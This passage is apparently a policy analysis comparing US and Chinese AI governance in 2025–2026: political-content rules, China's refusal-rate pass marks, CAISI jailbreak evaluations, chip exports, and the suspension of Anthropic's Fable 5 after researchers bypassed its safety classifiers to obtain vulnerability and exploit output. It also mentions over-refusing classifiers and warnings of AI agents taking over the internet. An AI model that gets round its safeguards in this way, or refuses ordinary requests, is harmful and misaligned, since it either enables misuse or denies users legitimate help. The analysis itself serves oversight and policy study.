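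The accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six companies. The White House announced these dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
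- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The controls should monitor the "alignment" of models in critical areas, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. The companies set the minimum standards themselves, so the dates will more readily show whether they have created the right offices than whether those offices work. An auditor's report that delayed a launch would be stronger evidence that they work.

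At the same meeting, the participants repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Officials were evidently assessing at least one danger outside the June order's formal process.

### Super Intelligence, the name and the task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order renaming the technology within the executive branch. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows. The order does not change the wording of statutes.

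Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but in an American policy paper it can now mean an ordinary chatbot. A promise to manage the risks of superintelligence therefore doesn't show that officials are thinking about the hypothetical kind. As with *anquan*, readers have to check what the term means in each document.

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure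 operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News, citing Reuters. An intelligence chief could be expected to worry about rivals, and putting one in charge makes the group more likely to see AI as a contest between states. The group must consult a much wider range of people, but there is little evidence so far of how much influence they have.

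The leaders formally adopted a charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which should end around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, they agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The list covers both misuse and loss of control, and restores subjects that the June order left out. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

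The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, suggest enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The founding memorandum lists foreign states, international criminal organizations and fraudsters as the threats. Prosecutors look for a human offender, so the task force is unlikely to do much about a model that causes harm on its own.

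Michael is responsible for a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to Stan, the system's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections.

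Early reports of near misses would be very useful, especially if the government passed the lessons on to other developers. But the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that did not report. They can apply some indirect pressure, since Ferguson's agency enforces consumer protection law and the Pentagon can withhold contracts. Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, and would now have to report its mistakes through a system that a senior Pentagon official is building.

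## Do both states treat a model's political content as a security matter?

The Chinese government openly treats a model's political content as a security matter. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to show that the chatbot seldom produces banned political content, and one stated purpose of the rule is to protect national security. The Trump administration treats political bias in American models as a fault in a product the government buys, but it treats Chinese models' agreement with the Communist Party as a possible threat to national security.

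### How a chatbot gets approved in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Seven government bodies issued them, including the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator, the CAC. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not offer illegal content, including anything that:

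- incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
- spreads fake and harmful information

The same item lists harm to the nation's image and danger to national security, so an unflattering answer about China could count as a security problem. The article also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so approval depends only partly on politics.

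A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could influence what many people think or get them to act together. A general chatbot almost certainly meets this description, while a tool that only fills in invoices probably doesn't. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

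The company's duties continue after launch. The Chinese central government holds it responsible, as the producer, for whatever its chatbot writes. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the content to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which presumably means blocking it.

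### The tests and their pass marks

The Measures don't set a numerical limit on banned content. The limits are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that supports the filing process. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist core values and nine under discrimination. The other fourteen concern commercial violations, individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding bad content. It must include at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for the other fourteen risks.

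Checks begin with the training data. The company must not use a website or other source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". The company then filters all the data it has collected. Reviewers check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent of them must be clean.

To test the model itself, the company prepares three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

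| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the 90 per cent requirement is in the main text. The banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". A regulator might therefore accept another method, but a company seeking approval has little reason to try one.

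The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, national image and heroic martyrs, so that a company cannot pass with a model that changes the subject whenever a user mentions politics.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Of 1,000 answers, 930 are clean, so it passes the first test with 93 per cent. It refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, five more than required. But it fails for being too cautious, because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer and the limit is 15.

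The company retrains the model to refuse less often. The new version wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it refuses 280 of the 300 it should refuse, five too few to pass, so it fails again. To pass, it has to distinguish reliably between requests such as a question about how China's legislature works and a request for a leaflet against the socialist system.

A model could also reach these averages despite a serious failure. If the first bank has the minimum of 50 questions on subversion among 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25. A model could get all of them wrong and still score 97.5 per cent. The refusal bank needs only 20 such questions among 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, so a model that answered all of them instead of refusing could still pass that test with 96 per cent. A Chinese regulator seems very unlikely to accept such a model, so approval probably requires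 better results on the most sensitive subjects than the published rates do.

Compliance may be looser elsewhere. According to *Translation Snapshot* (2025) from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, it is unclear how far companies will follow such rules as they rush to develop new models. A company in a hurry might neglect its training data records but still be very careful about subversion.

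The standard applies the 90 per cent requirement to the model's original output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by adding a filter that hides bad answers from users, and has to change the model itself. If it then publishes the model's weights, they include the effects of the political training. This probably helps to explain why American testers find Chinese censorship in models they run on their own computers.

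### The "woke AI" order

Trump signed an order on political bias in AI on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) is narrower than that remark. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

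- *Truth-seeking*: models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI". It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, and another whose output rejected misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The wording resembles a securitizing move, but the threat it describes is to a product's reliability, not the nation's survival. Trump also told officials to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate, which suggests he did not consider the bias itself a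 national security threat.

Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, gave agencies their instructions that December, three weeks late, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told them to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests, its content filters, and details of any training done abroad.

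It may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The answer could reveal that a developer had altered a model to meet China's standard. Read literally, the question would also cover changes made for the European Union or California.

The guidance sets no minimum score that a model must meet. If an employee reports that an agency's chatbot changed the race of a historical figure in a picture, for example, the vendor gets a reasonable time to correct the problem and keep the contract. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. NSPM-11 has since imposed a related rule on national security agencies,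 forbidding them to use AI to embed ideological bias.

Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need only amend those contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. Her criticism is fair, but light enforcement also leaves officials less room to use the order against views they dislike. A larger problem is that the order names only one ideology, DEI. A model with a deliberate conservative slant would breach the neutrality principle just as clearly, but a vendor could reasonably doubt that officials would look as hard for that slant.

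### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan also called for tests of how closely leading Chinese models follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, published its first results on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives. The test used a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

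The difference is less dramatic in absolute terms. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the models, V3.1, followed misleading Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English responses and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent.

The security argument seems to be about foreign influence, since one of CAISI's tasks is to assess "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI. CAISI's announcement warned that censorship, along with security flaws, might pose a risk to American national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Yet the same evaluation found a much larger gap on a more direct danger. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded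 to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI gave the model a "CCP alignment score", which is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answer agrees with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

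The score may also miss much of what people normally mean by censorship. A model that refuses to discuss a subject doesn't repeat any talking points, so it could score well. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that measured refusals. Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of 145 politically sensitive questions, and Western models refused at most 3 per cent. Refusals on that scale would fail China's own test if Chinese regulators thought the model should answer those questions, but the companies probably count many of them as questions to refuse.

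Other evidence complicates the picture of Chinese models as mouthpieces for the Party:

- Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said the United Nations and others had documented this extensively. One candid answer doesn't show how often the model is candid, but it does show that censorship is uneven. Ozerov also counts favourable descriptions of the Chinese government as a pro-China lean, judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, and a Chinese reader might not accept that as neutral.
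- Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, distilled from the first, said there was evidence that the state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. An American company that builds on a Chinese model may therefore not inherit its politics.
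- American models have a milder form of the same problem. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, a newsletter article, summarizes a study in *Nature* that found Claude and OpenAI models much more likely to agree with Beijing when questioned in Chinese. The researchers blame the large amount of state media in Chinese-language training data. Some of what CAISI measures in Chinese models may have the same cause, though comparing them with American models partly allows for this.

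The US think tank CNAS (2026) claims that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model". CAISI's results don't fit this well. As of December 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, even though CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's newer V3.1.

Two later evaluations include no political score. In April 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking skills, resistance to attack, and safeguards against misuse. CAISI has not explained the omission, but these subjects are more relevant to catastrophic risk than political content is.

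GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, and it never refused in ten tasks on developing software exploits. CAISI tested a downloaded copy, so its results don't cover any extra filters on Z.ai's own service. Still, because China's standard doesn't test for help with weapons, a developer can train a model to refuse questions about subversion often enough to pass without training it to refuse questions about dangerous biology.

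### Censorship or a customer's choice?

| | China's rules for public chatbots | The "woke AI" order | CAISI's political tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy | Selected Chinese models |
| Political fault | Subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image | Distorted facts, undisclosed partisan judgments | Agreement with Party talking points |
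| Penalty | No approval, suspension, prosecution in serious cases | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal | None, apart from bad publicity |
| What is protected | Party rule and social stability, as well as individual rights | Reliable answers for the government and the public it serves | American users and national security |

The two governments are arguably alike, since both have decided which political faults a model may not have and present their own preferences as accuracy. China's standard calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", while the American order calls for truth and objectivity. The US government also has unusual influence as a customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) calls it tech's biggest buyer and expects companies to weigh their content decisions against the administration's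 whims. If a company does not want to maintain a separate model for federal agencies, a condition on government sales could change the answers all its users get.

The Executive Office of the President argues in the order that a condition on purchases is not censorship. The order says that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate private AI models but has a duty not to buy untruthful ones. In the US, a developer can turn down federal contracts and sell the same model to everyone else, while in China, a developer whose chatbot fails cannot legally offer it to the mainland public. China's standard also calls for companies to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal content. The American order places no limits on what anyone may ask.

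The reply is right about the most important difference, whether a company and its users can go elsewhere. The worry about a single model for everyone is also weaker than it looks, because a vendor can often give the same model different instructions for agencies, and Vought lists such customization among the tools agencies may ask about. But a government can use contracts to punish a company for its views. Although the California ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights concerned limits on military use, not "woke" answers, other vendors have reason to take note.

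The distinction would also matter less if the United States began to regulate political bias in models the government doesn't buy. According to The Gold Report, the Federal Trade Commission is considering a rule that would make AI companies disclose any political or ideological bias they programmed into their products. A company could still sell a biased model if it disclosed the bias, so the rule would be far less restrictive than China's. But federal officials would then decide what counts as bias in chatbots the public uses.

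## Do both states put competition and control before catastrophic-risk safety?

Both governments mostly put competition and control before catastrophic-risk safety, but not for every kind of catastrophe. Neither makes developers test a model for biological weapons risk or loss of control before release, although both require detailed tests for other purposes. US officials have taken cyberattacks more seriously, and in June 2026 they issued an order that took two leading models offline. Competition and control don't always come first. China relaxed its draft rules for chatbots in 2023 to help its AI industry grow, and the United States later licensed sales of powerful chips to China, its main rival.

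### A test of subordination

One aim is subordinate to another if it gives way when the two conflict. An aim listed second isn't necessarily subordinate. A hospital might list patient safety after medical excellence in its mission statement and still cancel an operation because the surgeon is unwell.

Four kinds of evidence can show whether a government subordinates catastrophic-risk safety:

- *Stated priorities*: which aim the government ranks first in its texts
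- *Binding duties*: what companies must do, as opposed to what officials recommend
- *Power to stop a release*: which body has it, and on what grounds
- *Choices in collisions*: what the government did when it could not fully achieve two aims at once

The choices are the best evidence because they come closest to the definition, and the stated priorities are the weakest. A missing duty or power is harder to interpret. It may be missing because another aim took priority or because officials have not written it yet.

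| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | Political security first; development and security "together" | Technological dominance first; testing for dangerous models included |
| Binding duties | Tests of political content, rights and reliability; weapons and loss of control only in guidance | Chip exporters must meet strict conditions; federal testing of models is voluntary |
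| Power to stop a release | The internet regulator can refuse registration, mainly over content, rights and reliability | The Commerce Department can use export controls, on national security grounds |
| Choices in collisions | Growth over tighter control (2023); self-reliance over more American chips (2026); no offer to slow down (2026) | Chip sales over a stricter ban (2025–26); cyber security over an open release (June 2026); refusal to slow down (September 2026) |

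### Stated priorities

Chinese doctrine puts political security first, and the US Action Plan puts technological dominance first. Neither government says what officials should do if preventing a catastrophe would conflict with its top priority. Officials in both countries can also use the official priorities to justify opposite policies. China's rule that development and security be planned together can be used this way, and American officials have done the same with "leadership".

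The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep its edge, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China a somewhat older chip, the Nvidia H200, and gave much the same reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says the change is necessary for the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

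Either policy might be right, but because the same priority supports both, we can't use it to predict much about what officials will do. They do have to justify their choices in terms of that priority, though. An American official who wanted to withhold chips from a Chinese laboratory because it was careless with dangerous models would probably have to present this as a way of staying ahead.

### Binding duties

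The January rule requires an American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale to test samples from a shipment of H200 chips before a company exports it to China. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

The US government requires an outside check on how fast an exported chip is, but it has no comparable requirement for companies that release frontier models to the public, even to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI's tests and the review under the June 2026 order are voluntary, and under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor.

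China has a similar imbalance, since its national standard requires test questions about subversion but none about biological weapons.

Some of this imbalance probably has a technical cause. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but measuring how much a model helps an amateur biologist may take weeks of work with volunteers. Earlier documents from both governments had addressed the subject. A February 2024 draft of China's standard directed companies to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, and Biden's NSM-25 directed agencies to plan classified tests for them. Yet China's final standard contains no such test, and the public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention the subject. It seems more likely that both governments gave these risks low priority than that they were unable to write the rules.

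The Action Plan's proposal on screening orders for custom DNA comes closest to a binding duty on catastrophic risk. It places no burden on AI developers, so it doesn't show what the administration would do if safety measures slowed them down.

### The power to stop a release: Fable and Mythos

China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing to register it, but it is not known to have done so over catastrophic risk. The United States has no registration system, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally apply to goods and technology going abroad, to take two models off the market.

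Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

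Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after it learned of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country.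 She also quotes a source who said that officials planning the June order had discussed banning foreigners from working on such models but never put the idea in a draft.

Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check.

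Senior Anthropic executives then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company addressed their security concerns. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the new safeguards. The classifier also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

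This case counts against the claim that Washington always puts competition before safety. An administration that had promised to remove rules stopped a leading American company from selling its best public model, three days after launch, over the risk of misuse. The company lost nearly three weeks of sales, and the resulting safeguards apply to users everywhere.

But the order restricted access by nationality. It would have barred a security team at a British hospital, yet it did nothing to stop an American criminal from trying the same trick. Officials trying to prevent a catastrophe would care more about what users could do with the model than about their nationality. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is not what researchers mean by the word.

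It is also unclear how far this power reaches. Export controls suit a model with foreign users or foreign staff, but they would be an awkward way to stop an American company from running a dangerous model internally with American employees. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute. Congress would have to pass that statute.

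### China's draft rules of 2023

China's goals of control and growth came into conflict soon after ChatGPT appeared. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures for generative AI that would have been very hard to obey. Companies would have had to ensure that their training data was accurate and their models' output was true. If a model produced banned content, the company would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. Officials could have fined companies up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

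No developer could guarantee that a language model's answers would always be true. Under the final measures, published that July, companies only have to take effective steps to make training data and answers more accurate. The drafters also narrowed the security assessment and removed the three-month deadline and the specific fine, though companies can still face penalties under other laws. They added support for Chinese chips, algorithms and shared computing resources, and an instruction to give development and security equal weight.

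The CAC published the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. Promoting industry is part of their job, so they probably contributed to the changes.

The government clearly made some concessions to growth by dropping technical demands that might have kept Chinese chatbots off the market. But it kept the ban on inciting subversion and the duty to uphold core socialist values. It therefore set the limits to maintain political control, and took growth into account when deciding how much companies had to spend on staying within them.

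This argument was not about catastrophic risk. The draft contained no test for weapons or loss of control, so the final version didn't weaken one. The final measures do, however, expressly exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. This change freed researchers from rules about chatbot content but also left internal use of a dangerous model outside the measures.

### Licensed chips for China

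The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a similar AMD chip in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The January rule put this into effect, and officials now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it.

The rule caps a chip's shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 400,000 to China. The cap is meant to keep China's computing capacity below America's. None of the rule's conditions concerns whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities.

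Trump's choice is hard to explain if keeping ahead of China always comes first. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but Chinese companies could still use it to train advanced models. The fee and the diplomacy suggest other motives, though supporters of the sales could argue that Chinese dependence on American chips is itself an advantage. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

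Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries came in August and that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

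Beijing kept the chips out, accepting slower AI progress to give Chinese chipmakers a market and reduce its dependence on an American supplier. It would presumably have let them in if its priority had been to get the most powerful AI as soon as possible. The decision fits the doctrine's emphasis on technology under China's own control. It may also have slowed some dangerous research, but nothing suggests that this was the purpose.

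Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments, after selling $2.4 billion of these products to China in one quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

A day earlier, the Trump administration had also announced restrictions on Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres in other countries. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had just complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.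 The law firm takes this as a sign of a split within the government.

Such splits complicate any claim about what "the United States" puts first. Treasury and Commerce officials ranked the same aims differently within a single week. Still, the reported arguments over chips were all about technological advantage, trade and good relations with China. Nobody seems to have asked how more computing power would affect the risk of losing control of a model.

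### The refusal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would need China's cooperation. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He also argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment.

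KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that both governments responded two days later. Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

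Trump rejects a slowdown outright, citing competition. Guo's position is less clear. He was responding to an essay proposing that China help slow AI down and that the United States hold China back, and he directed his criticism at the second proposal. A Chinese official could reject that bargain and still support a slowdown on equal terms. But Guo had an easy opportunity to propose one and talked about American behaviour instead. A senior Chinese security official had also just published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation.

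Declining one proposal for a slowdown doesn't prove that a government puts safety second, since it might think a slowdown would be impossible to verify or that better safeguards would achieve more. Trump could also point to the White House accord two weeks later, but companies can follow it without slowing down, so it didn't require him to choose between safety and competition.

### Does securitization help or harm safety?

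Critics worry that the language of threats draws governments into a race and makes them less willing to cooperate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for this language in their twenty-five American texts. They call these texts speech acts because the speakers have the authority or influence to shape what others believe. The press articles came from CNN and the New York Times. They started with labels based on securitization theory, added more after a first reading, and ended up with thirty. They counted the labels and also read the passages in context.

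The researchers found the clearest contrast between two official documents. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 per cent of the labels concerned regulation and fewer than 2 per cent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, 3 per cent concerned regulation and 11 per cent concerned militarization. That report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers conclude that how officials describe AI depends partly on their institution's purpose. Politics may matter too, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but the researchers consider the evidence inconclusive.

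These explanations are hard to separate because the commission's report and Biden's order differ in institution, year and administration. The government documents in the sample were also chosen because they explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so it's no surprise that "security" and "risk" were the most common labels. Comparisons between documents are therefore more useful than the totals.

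Word counts can't show how the language affected what governments did, so they base their case about consequences on theory and history. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that past attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. They think national securitization could lead states to militarize AI, take less care and resist international agreements. In an extreme case, a country might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive system. They would prefer governments to bring AI risks into ordinary regulation over time.

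In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of an AI race makes countries less secure even by the standards of those who use it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, and he finds this belief among politicians and companies. His examples include OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that never became law.

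He doesn't dispute that there is a race. He asks whether deregulation would help to win it, and rejects three assumptions:

- *The lead will last.* Abiri says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage.
- *Regulation slows innovation.* He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and draws on research into environmental regulation, which a major review found had generally small effects on competitiveness.
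- *Racing makes a country safer.* He argues that without rules, cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation will spread in the near term, help with biological weapons will become widely available after that, and countries will eventually deploy very advanced AI that they can't control.

Abiri's point about short leads is persuasive, and reports in 2026 that Chinese models matched American ones by some measures support it. But it also means his argument supports some forms of regulation better than others. If dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, rules for American developers will protect Americans only until a foreign model catches up. Tests that make an American company delay a release would achieve much less unless other countries had similar tests. Some rules, such as DNA screening, avoid this problem.

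The evidence on innovation is also indirect. Car makers adapted to emissions standards over many years, while a three-month delay may take up a large part of a frontier model's useful life.

The case for securitization is that security agencies have information and powers that safety researchers lack. Their classified information about weapons and attackers lets them run tests that a university can't. They can keep the results secret, which matters when a test shows exactly how to misuse a model. They also have authority. A safety researcher who found a hole in Fable's safeguards could have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a reply, while the Commerce Department got the model withdrawn the same evening.

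Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept part of this case. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, it may force developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make other countries safer. They make a similar point about guarding model weights against China. They add that a state can usually act sooner than an international body, and that countries gave up biological weapons programmes for their own reasons before they negotiated a treaty. They think the results depend on which threat a government has in mind and what it does about it.

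The Fable episode supports both sides. Security officials quickly got stronger safeguards, along with a promise from Anthropic of earlier access to future models, staff to help government testers, and computing power for their research. But because of the secrecy, Anthropic received an order without detailed reasons and had to guess what to fix. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, officials used great authority against a small problem, a mistake that published criteria would have made less likely.

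Abiri's theory doesn't predict this episode very well. Talk of national security led the government to restrict a model rather than leave it alone, probably because officials were thinking about what attackers could do with Fable. They have much more reason to remove restrictions when the danger they have in mind is China getting ahead.

### Where "subordinate" is too strong

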